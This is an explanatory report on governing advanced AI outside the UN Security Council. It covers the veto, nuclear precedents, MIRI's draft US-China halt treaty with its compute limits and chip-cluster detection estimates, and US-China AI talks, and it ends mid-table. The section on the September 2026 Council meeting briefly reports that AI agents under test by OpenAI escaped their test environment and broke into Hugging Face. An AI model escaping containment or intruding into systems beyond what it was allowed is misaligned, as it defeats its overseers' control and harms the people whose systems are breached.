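# AI governance outside the UN Security Council: how proposed and existing frameworks deal with the great powers

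## Why AI governance designs avoid the Security Council

Governments' efforts to set common international rules for artificial intelligence are mostly voluntary, taking the form of declarations, summits and technical standards. The fifteen-member United Nations Security Council is the only international body that can issue orders on peace and security that nearly every country has promised to obey. Most designs for governing advanced AI nevertheless avoid it, because each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any substantive decision. A serious rule would have to restrain the AI industries of two of them, China and the United States.

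*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 percent. Developers train and run their models on such machines, so these shares give a fair idea of who could build the most capable systems, though they exclude smaller machines. A rule that bound every country except these two would cover about a tenth of that computing power. A rule that left out only China would cover about 85 percent, but the United States has little reason to accept limits that China does not. For AI, the great powers are therefore the United States and China, because their participation decides whether an agreement can work, though some proposals add Russia.

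### How the Council makes a binding decision

In Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's coercive powers come under Chapter VII. It first determines, under Article 39, that peace is under threat or has broken down, or that a state has committed aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as sanctions or the interruption of communications. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 allows military action. None of these powers is limited to a particular technology. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the independent group Security Council Report, describes the Article 39 finding as political rather than strictly legal. Council members have wide latitude in making it, and in 2014 they declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa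 a threat to peace. They could make the same finding about a dangerous AI system.

A Security Council resolution on a substantive matter needs at least nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member's abstention does not block it. The Council also issues presidential statements, which need consensus among all fifteen members and create no obligations of this kind.

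*Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* (Wang, 2025) counts 323 vetoes since the UN's founding: 159 by the Soviet Union or Russia, 93 by the United States, 32 by Britain, 21 by China and 18 by France. The count understates the veto's effect because, as Wang points out, diplomats who learn that a permanent member will vote no often drop the draft or remove the language it objects to before the vote.

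Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify under Article 108. Wang, who heads a think tank in Beijing, proposes a milder change that would let two-thirds of an enlarged Council and two-thirds of the General Assembly together override a veto by one permanent member, but not by two acting together. The five would have to agree to this too. Since 2013, France and Mexico have asked only that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, without getting all five to agree.

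### An accusation against a permanent member

Suppose a treaty caps the computing power used to train any single AI model and leaves punishment to the Security Council. Electricity data and chip records then suggest that a permanent member is running a training job far above the cap.

The process initially favors the accusers. Any UN member can write to the Council about a dispute and ask for a meeting, and nine votes are enough to hold one because the veto doesn't apply to procedural questions. The accused state then has to answer in public, and it will probably deny everything and attack the evidence. Russia has already made this argument about cyberattacks. Security Council Report quotes its warning that Council debates may turn into an exchange of unsubstantiated allegations until somebody solves the problem of attribution.

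Next the accusers ask for an investigation under Article 34. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but the Council has seldom applied this rule, and an ally with a permanent seat could cast the veto instead. The duty to abstain does not extend to Chapter VII. When the Council votes on a draft resolution that declares the training run a threat to the peace, orders it stopped and cuts off chip imports until inspectors confirm the shutdown, the accused state can therefore vote too. It vetoes the draft, although the other fourteen members vote yes.

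When the Security Council deadlocks, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures under a procedure known as "Uniting for Peace". Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and none has a veto. Wang cites the Suez Crisis of 1956, when the Assembly created the UN's first peacekeeping force. But that force operated by consent, which a state in the middle of a forbidden training run is unlikely to give. Beyond the Assembly, other states can only act on their own, for example through sanctions and export bans or, in the extreme case, sabotage and war.

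The case is hypothetical, but it follows a real voting pattern. Russia has blocked any meaningful Council response to its own war in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States has vetoed ceasefire resolutions on Gaza, which shows that the veto can also protect a permanent member's allies. Even without the veto, the other fourteen members would have to coerce a nuclear-armed country, and if that country were the United States or China, much of their own trade would depend on it.

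### The Council's record on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative. The United States convened another in December 2024 and South Korea an open debate in September 2025, with informal sessions in between on disinformation and on trustworthy AI. None of these meetings produced a binding rule. Security Council Report finds only one Council text devoted to technology in its own right, a presidential statement on scientific developments that Switzerland drafted in October 2024. Earlier drafts apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports to the Council, and referred to expert advice. Negotiators removed both passages and a reference to anticipating the effects of science, but kept a promise to take those effects into account.

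On 23 September 2026, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI during its month as chair. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards and ways to verify commitments.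 States could negotiate all of these without a Chapter VII resolution.

The permanent members took different positions. France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN framework, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to proceed by consensus between governments. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The meeting was a briefing, with nothing for members to vote on.

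Even modest institutional steps look out of reach. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* says that a dedicated subsidiary body or agenda item on AI would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. It adds that the debates could still have a slower effect, since phrases such as "meaningful human control" may become customary international law if states repeat them in enough speeches and resolutions. But custom usually forms over years, while the UN panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The July break-in was apparently not severe enough to make it feasible.

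### The Baruch Plan

At the Council's 2025 debate, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said that the UN's central concern at its founding in 1945 was how to manage the emerging threat of nuclear weapons, according to remarks quoted by the Stimson Center. The first American proposal for managing that threat challenged the veto directly.

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, license the harmless ones and carry out inspections worldwide. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The plan left the veto unchanged on all other matters.

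Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a treaty banning nuclear weapons and destroy any they owned within three months, and the veto would stay as it was. Only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time. To Moscow, Baruch's plan seemed to let America keep its bombs until the last stage while inspectors toured Soviet territory, and to let a majority friendly to Washington vote on the penalties. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, which it first tested in August 1949. The Commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved the Commission's work.

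It is debatable how much the veto clause mattered. Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared the plan that Baruch built on, thought the clause was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would know that they might have to fight, whatever the voting rule, so the clause added provocation without adding security. Baruch replied that a treaty without sure punishment offers false comfort, and that no state should give up its weapons in exchange for one. Acheson seems right about the limits of the voting rule, since a vote of ten to one does not disarm a state. But the Soviet Union also objected to foreign ownership and inspection, and would probably have refused the plan even with the veto intact. The dispute over sequence has little to do with uranium itself, because a state that leads in any technology wants verification before it gives anything up, while a state that is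 behind wants the leader to disarm before it accepts inspection.

### What the nuclear bargain gave the great powers

Later institutions won the great powers' consent by giving them privileges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Each state on its 35-member Board of Governors has one vote, and none has a veto. But the outgoing Board fills about thirteen of the seats, and must choose the states most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and by region. The agency's full membership elects the rest. The established nuclear powers can therefore stay on the Board indefinitely without standing for election.

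The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the five permanent members of the Security Council. They may keep their weapons for now, but they promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and opens its nuclear material to IAEA inspection, and in return gains access to civilian nuclear technology. The five submit to inspection only the plants they choose to offer.

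Nearly every state accepted these unequal terms, though India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. Those that joined did so partly to get civilian nuclear technology and partly because a country that gave up the bomb was safer if its neighbours did too. Many non-nuclear states still complain that the nuclear powers have not disarmed as promised.

Punishing violators still depends largely on the Security Council. When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's Board can cut off technical help and recommend that the full membership suspend the violator's rights, which takes a two-thirds vote. It also reports the case to the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The five agreed on sanctions against North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that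 monitored those sanctions. The Council took no action after the Board reported Syria in 2011.

Under a 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A similar clause might be of some use in an AI treaty, but so far no permanent member has accepted one that could be used against itself.

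### The General Assembly's track

The UN also addresses AI through the General Assembly, which has no veto and cannot compel states to act. The Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions and delivered its first report in July 2026. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the evidence. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was open to all 193 member states, companies, academics and civil society groups.

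The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, while most other groups put safety first. A design that offers only restraint will therefore have trouble winning over the governments whose numbers would give it authority. Some participants in an expert discussion later that month saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI rules, while others found the talk abstract. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

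In the General Assembly's general debate in New York in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier. The speeches and declarations that week went further than the Dialogue had. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control, a plea by Secretary-General António Guterres for "responsible pacing", and calls for stronger controls from the French and Finnish presidents. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such controls, and is not a neutral observer. The summary also reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States, which has three-quarters of the largest machines' computing power, therefore stood outside the consensus that the others were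 trying to build.

### Four questions for any alternative

The Security Council cannot punish the states that matter most, and the General Assembly cannot compel any state to act, so governments and researchers have designed alternatives. These range from a proposed treaty under a US-China council with its own vetoes to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has founded. Four questions help distinguish them.

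Arrangements differ first in which states can join. Some are open to any state, while others are clubs that admit only states meeting a condition, such as shared values, technical capability or an invitation from the founders. A club can move faster, but it may leave out the state whose conduct worries its members.

Governance designs also differ in who makes decisions. The great powers may hold vetoes, as in the Security Council, or near-permanent seats without vetoes, as at the IAEA. Weighted voting, which gives some members more votes than others, is an intermediate option. Consensus, which sounds more equal than any of these, in practice gives every member a veto.

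Inspections, chip tracking and intelligence are means of verification, which detects breaches of the rules. The nuclear record suggests that enforcement, meaning what happens to the violator afterwards, is much harder to arrange.

Finally, a design raises the question of legitimacy, or why the states it leaves out or gives a smaller voice should accept its right to make rules. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation: people accept a rule because they, or representatives they can hold to account, had a say in it. Output legitimacy comes from results, and people may accept a rule they had no part in because it solves their problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made an input argument when he told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions about AI (Reuters,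 *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The Global Dialogue has a strong claim to input legitimacy but few results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is nearly the opposite, because its terms are openly unequal but most states tolerate them since few countries have built the bomb.

No single body has to do well on all four questions. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) argues against making a single governing institution the goal for the foreseeable future. It favours many parallel efforts, with the UN as the place that can convene the most states. International relations scholars call such a set of overlapping institutions, with none in charge of the rest, a regime complex. States can begin where they already agree, and the complex can survive a great power leaving any one part. However, a great power can also join only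 the parts that place no obligations on it.

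## A treaty run by a US-China council: the MIRI draft

On 18 November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, published a draft agreement that would put the United States and China jointly in charge of a worldwide halt to training more capable AI systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles, each with a commentary and historical precedents. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if built with methods like today's, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify stopping. The halt might last decades, though people could keep using existing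 AI systems.

MIRI's draft treaty gives vetoes to only the United States and China, compared with five countries on the UN Security Council, on the theory that any AI agreement needs them both.

### Who decides

Article III puts the agreement under an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves surprise inspections. It also appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, which it can renew once or cut short. The Technical Body tracks chips, monitors how their owners use them and decides which research is too dangerous. The Council can act only if both powers agree, and either can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Only Council members pay into the regular budget.

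In an emergency, the Director-General can change a training limit or the boundary of forbidden research without prior approval. The change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it.

Any other country that joins accepts the same restrictions as the founders but gets much less influence. It may send a representative to the division that classifies research, suggest amendments, request an inspection and attend a review conference every three years. The Council may invite the country to a discussion and show it secret information, but the country cannot vote. Amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them, even for member countries that opposed them.

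The draft has no article on how a country joins or how the Council grows. Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power, or with leverage over AI development, may negotiate seats, but they deliberately do not say which states. Adding a seat would change the governance structure and so require an amendment, which means either the United States or China could keep any candidate out. Both would have a reason to, since each new member would also have a veto. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two countries. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, would not sign the treaty but would accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

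A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is far less unequal. It accompanies the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Five of the fifteen seats on the treaty's council go to the permanent members of the Security Council, and a conference of all parties elects the other ten members by region. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority can order an inspection. A great power could lose such a vote, which is a good reason for it not to sign. Scher and colleagues removed the possibility of being outvoted, saying that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities.

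A member may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties. During that year it must move its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining members may still use force against it if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. A government that leaves to build superintelligence is unlikely to dismantle its own equipment first, so the clause serves mainly as a warning.

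### Limits on training and on chips

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and requires neither for smaller ones. Further training (post-training) of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

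This ceiling is low because Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for better algorithms, though they call all their numbers guesses. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The treaty would let their owners keep running these models.

In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the training site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. A company in São Paulo training a translation model with 10²³ FLOP would need approval from both, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body may exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

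Counting operations is useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, must be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Owners keep their chips, but those with small clusters may have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Members have 120 days to declare these clusters, though an appendix allows two years for finding the smallest ones.

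The figure of sixteen chips follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so sixteen chips would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10²² operations would take about 18 days and 10²⁴ would take about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent efficiency and a less precise number format that runs twice as fast, and arrive at 7.3 days and two years.

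The owner of the largest legal unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower limit within weeks, breaking the reporting rule without any inspector seeing it. Reaching the upper limit on such a cluster is impractical. A determined cheater would use more than sixteen chips, so the table applies the same 40 percent assumption to larger hidden clusters and adds Scher and colleagues' view of how hard each would be to find.

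| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Starts to become difficult |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

A cluster of about a thousand chips is the worrying case, because it reaches the ceiling in a month and might escape notice. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, outside ordinary sales records. A cheater might also link many small clusters over the internet. At perfect efficiency, ten sets of sixteen chips would do in six months what one set does in five years. The draft bans research into such distributed training, and MIRI published a study in April 2026 on how to detect it.

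### A suspicion about a small country

Suppose a small country outside the agreement has bought five thousand smuggled chips and installed them in an old factory, where they could reach the ceiling in about six days.

Suppose an American satellite detects unusual heat and a new power line at a site in a country that never signed the treaty. A technician from the site contacts the Technical Body, and a member state offers the technician asylum, as Article X requires. The Technical Body passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Both are alarmed, so the Council quickly approves a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A member would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but this country can refuse because it is not a member.

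Members already deny the country AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They can then add sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, or appeal to the Security Council, where the US and China would vote together. If these measures fail, Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of the chips and military strikes on the hardware. A single member may take such action on credible evidence without a prior vote, and in an emergency it may skip the sanctions. It must publish its purpose and targets and stop once the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

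This would probably work against a small country, but its legality is doubtful. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, which a training run is not, and the target never consented to the agreement. As precedents they cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon with which the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Those cases show that strong states are willing to act this way, but don't establish that other states accept their right to. Sanctions alone may fail too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

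### A suspicion about China or the United States

If the same five thousand chips were in western China, American intelligence would find them in much the same way. The United States would file a formal concern, which China must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If China replied that the building was an aluminium smelter, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, which needs the consent of every Council member. If China refused, the formal process would stop.

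The Council cannot rule that China broke the agreement either, because a ruling also requires both votes. Without a ruling, it cannot order China to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. The Technical Body might order a pause in the training, but China can veto the order. If the site were in Texas, the United States could block the process in the same way. Either power could also protect a close ally, as permanent members do in the Security Council.

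Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. They reversed that default, so an inspection needs a vote to go ahead. Under the fifteen-member treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a majority could also send inspectors to China over its objection.

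Under the draft, each power would rely on its own intelligence instead. Article X commits the United States and China to separate verification efforts, and forbids each to hide prohibited activity from the other's satellites or interfere with those satellites. Foreign inspectors would already be working in both countries' declared data centres, and each country's officials would interview the other's AI researchers. A secret project would have to escape all of these checks, and its staff would have to keep quiet. If one power found convincing evidence, it could take Protective Actions against the other without the Council's permission.

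So each power ultimately complies because it fears that the other will notice a violation and strike. The draft treats a strike on China like a strike on a small country, although China has nuclear weapons. China would have promised not to regard a proportionate attack as a provocation, but it would almost certainly ignore that promise. The Council would then review the attack, and the United States could block a finding against itself. Dean Acheson's point about the Baruch Plan, that no voting rule settles whether to fight a great power, applies here too. The cheated power is more likely to resume its own training than to go to war, and the halt would then end.

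Such an agreement could still hold if cheating looked unattractive enough. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that each country needs only sufficient confidence that the other is also constrained, not trust. Whether inspections can provide that confidence depends partly on how fast a cheater could move. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a different US-China pause, finds that computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner and inspectors would have less time to catch it. MIRI's draft allows chip production to continue, and capping annual output would require both countries' votes. If existing chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a cheater could need a decade or more to catch up. Scher and colleagues considered this but did not want to lose the benefits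 of existing AI.

MIRI also describes a stronger safeguard that it left out of the draft. Each power could install switches in the other's clusters that would let it shut the clusters down permanently if it caught a violation. Because one government could use such a switch alone, the veto would no longer protect a violator. But each government could also disable part of the other's economy, and neither seems likely to accept that.

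### Can two powers bring in everyone else?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together without wider enforcement, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover almost every country with serious computing power.

MIRI expects most countries to join if the United States and China go first. Members could use AI chips under supervision and buy new ones, and poorer members would get technical help with monitoring. A November 2025 MIRI follow-up on countries that stay outside adds that members could ban imports of those countries' AI services. The threat to withhold chips is credible because so few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors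 in them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the specialized memory that AI chips use.

But this supply chain also means that the United States and China would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to enforce an agreement in which none of the three has a vote. The United States has persuaded allies to restrict chip exports before, but it did so to hold China back. Now it would be asking them to enforce rules that China helped to write and can veto. These governments could reasonably demand a seat on the Council in return, which would give it more than two vetoes.

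An export ban also doesn't affect the chips that outsiders already own. The tenth of large-scale computing power that lies outside the United States and China is far more than a forbidden training run needs. MIRI replies that chips wear out and become obsolete, and that most countries with large stocks depend on trade with one of the two powers. It concedes that AI researchers might move to non-member countries, that companies there could undercut members' firms, and that a government might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish in time. It argues that partial membership is still enough because projects outside the coalition would advance slowly, and the coalition would probably detect a serious one and could disrupt it.

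This is persuasive for a poor country with few chips, but much less so for Britain or France, which have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council. Scher and colleagues accept that such states will join only if it serves their interests, and they leave the terms to later bargaining. Partial membership would be "enough" only to gain time, because MIRI believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, and says that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove that risk.

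### The defensive alliance

Scher and colleagues admit that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI explains how this might change by analogy with wartime alliances. *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven cases in which rivals joined forces against an urgent threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that leaders in Washington and Beijing would likewise set aside their rivalry if they came to see superintelligence as a comparable danger.

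The analogy also explains why MIRI thinks ordinary deterrence would fail. Some governments and companies will believe they can control a superintelligence and profit from it, and threats may not deter people who expect unlimited power. The coalition therefore has to make building one impossible, as a wartime alliance sets out to defeat an enemy. Nonproliferation is a less exact comparison, because it keeps a dangerous technology from newcomers while its owners retain it, whereas MIRI's agreement would stop the superpowers too.

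MIRI concedes that critics could say the threat is not clear, not external or not beatable, and expects the threat to become clearer with time. The objection that it is not external seems the most serious. Persia and Nazi Germany were foreign invaders, whereas the United States and China would be allying against something that their own companies are trying to build and expect to profit from. The Soviet Union also had a non-aggression pact with Germany until Germany attacked it in 1941, so even a powerful enemy next door did not produce an alliance in advance. MIRI thinks an alliance against superintelligence would be too late if it formed only after an attack.

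Another difficulty is that the halt might have to last for decades. By MIRI's dates, the longest-lived of the seven coalitions, between China's Nationalists and Communists, lasted from 1936 to 1946 and ended in renewed civil war. MIRI also says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and a successful halt would make the threat look smaller every year.

### Objections to rule by two

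Weaker members would have no independent body to appeal to. If an American inspector refuses to allow a training run, or a member mistakenly bombs a building, the injured state can complain only to the Executive Council, where one of the two countries deciding the complaint may be the one it is complaining about. The Chemical Weapons Convention article that Scher and colleagues cite as their model encourages parties to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their draft leaves out the court.

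The MIRI draft defends the two-member Council on the grounds that power over AI is already this concentrated, and that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt faster. This explains why the United States and China might accept the design, but gives India or Brazil little reason to. The better argument for those countries is that the great powers would give up the dangerous technology along with everyone else, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require of the nuclear powers. Governments that take the danger seriously would get real protection in exchange for having no vote, but others would see the two leading countries forbidding everyone else to catch up. A plan for a coalition of middle powers has since borrowed the draft's verification articles.

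The agreement would also give governments new powers over their own citizens, including tracking researchers and punishing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But this could happen only if somebody learns to control one, which they think is unlikely with current methods. Their suggested safeguards, such as narrow legal authority and transparency, would matter more in practice than this comparison with the present course.

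### Better algorithms

A fixed limit on operations permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²³ in two years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in under seven months. The real rate may be much higher. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 suggested that the computation needed to catch up with existing models might fall sixtyfold in a year. If so, a year from now sixteen chips could train the same model in a month.

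For this reason Article VIII also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Enforcing this would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for interviews and embedded auditors. They concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. If an advance did spread, the Director-General could lower the training limits the same day, but after thirty days either power could let the old limits return.

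The draft is also designed for an early halt. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Once models can do much of AI research themselves, inspectors must also check what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which shows that training is not the only dangerous stage. Much of MIRI's follow-up work in 2026 has been technical, including studies of whether slow connections between chips can prevent training and how well training limits work when developers put more computing power into running their models.

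### The American lead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the United States' technological lead. They think the lead is not worth protecting if the race ends with a machine that nobody controls. Americans who think that outcome unlikely will see a large sacrifice with nothing in return. The trade rules add to the problem, because sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, and the United States could keep such chips from China only by using its veto. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the consent of both powers.

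The terms may look no better to China. The United States would keep its much larger share of computing power, which it could use to run existing models and, if the agreement collapsed, to train new ones. China would have halted while it was behind. This resembles the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko over the order of steps.

An appendix proposes smaller first steps to reduce the problem. The two governments would first declare that they will not use AI to start cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then tell each other about their data centres and largest training runs, and test inspection methods together before any limit took effect. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still noted that the political will for it did not exist. President Trump announced "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi Jinping in November,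 according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). These would belong at most to the opening stage.

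## Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed on far less than the halt MIRI proposes. By early December 2026 they had affirmed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, created a government dialogue on AI, and agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. American officials also speak of guardrails and an understanding on military AI, but neither appears in the published Chinese accounts. None of these arrangements is a treaty, and no other country takes part in them.

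### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the United States sent technical experts led by a White House adviser and a State Department official, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this mismatch arose because Beijing seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

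Later in 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced that it wanted to give a machine that decision, so the promise required little of them, and neither can check whether the other keeps it. It was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the 2026 dialogue, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped run it survived the change of US administration.

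### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks between their governments on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the US side. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle a few basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

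US and Chinese teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. The United States proposed an alert system there for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two leaders had approved a dialogue and an incident channel.

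The White House published its text late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese version followed on Saturday, as the seventh of eight results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in only a few words.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
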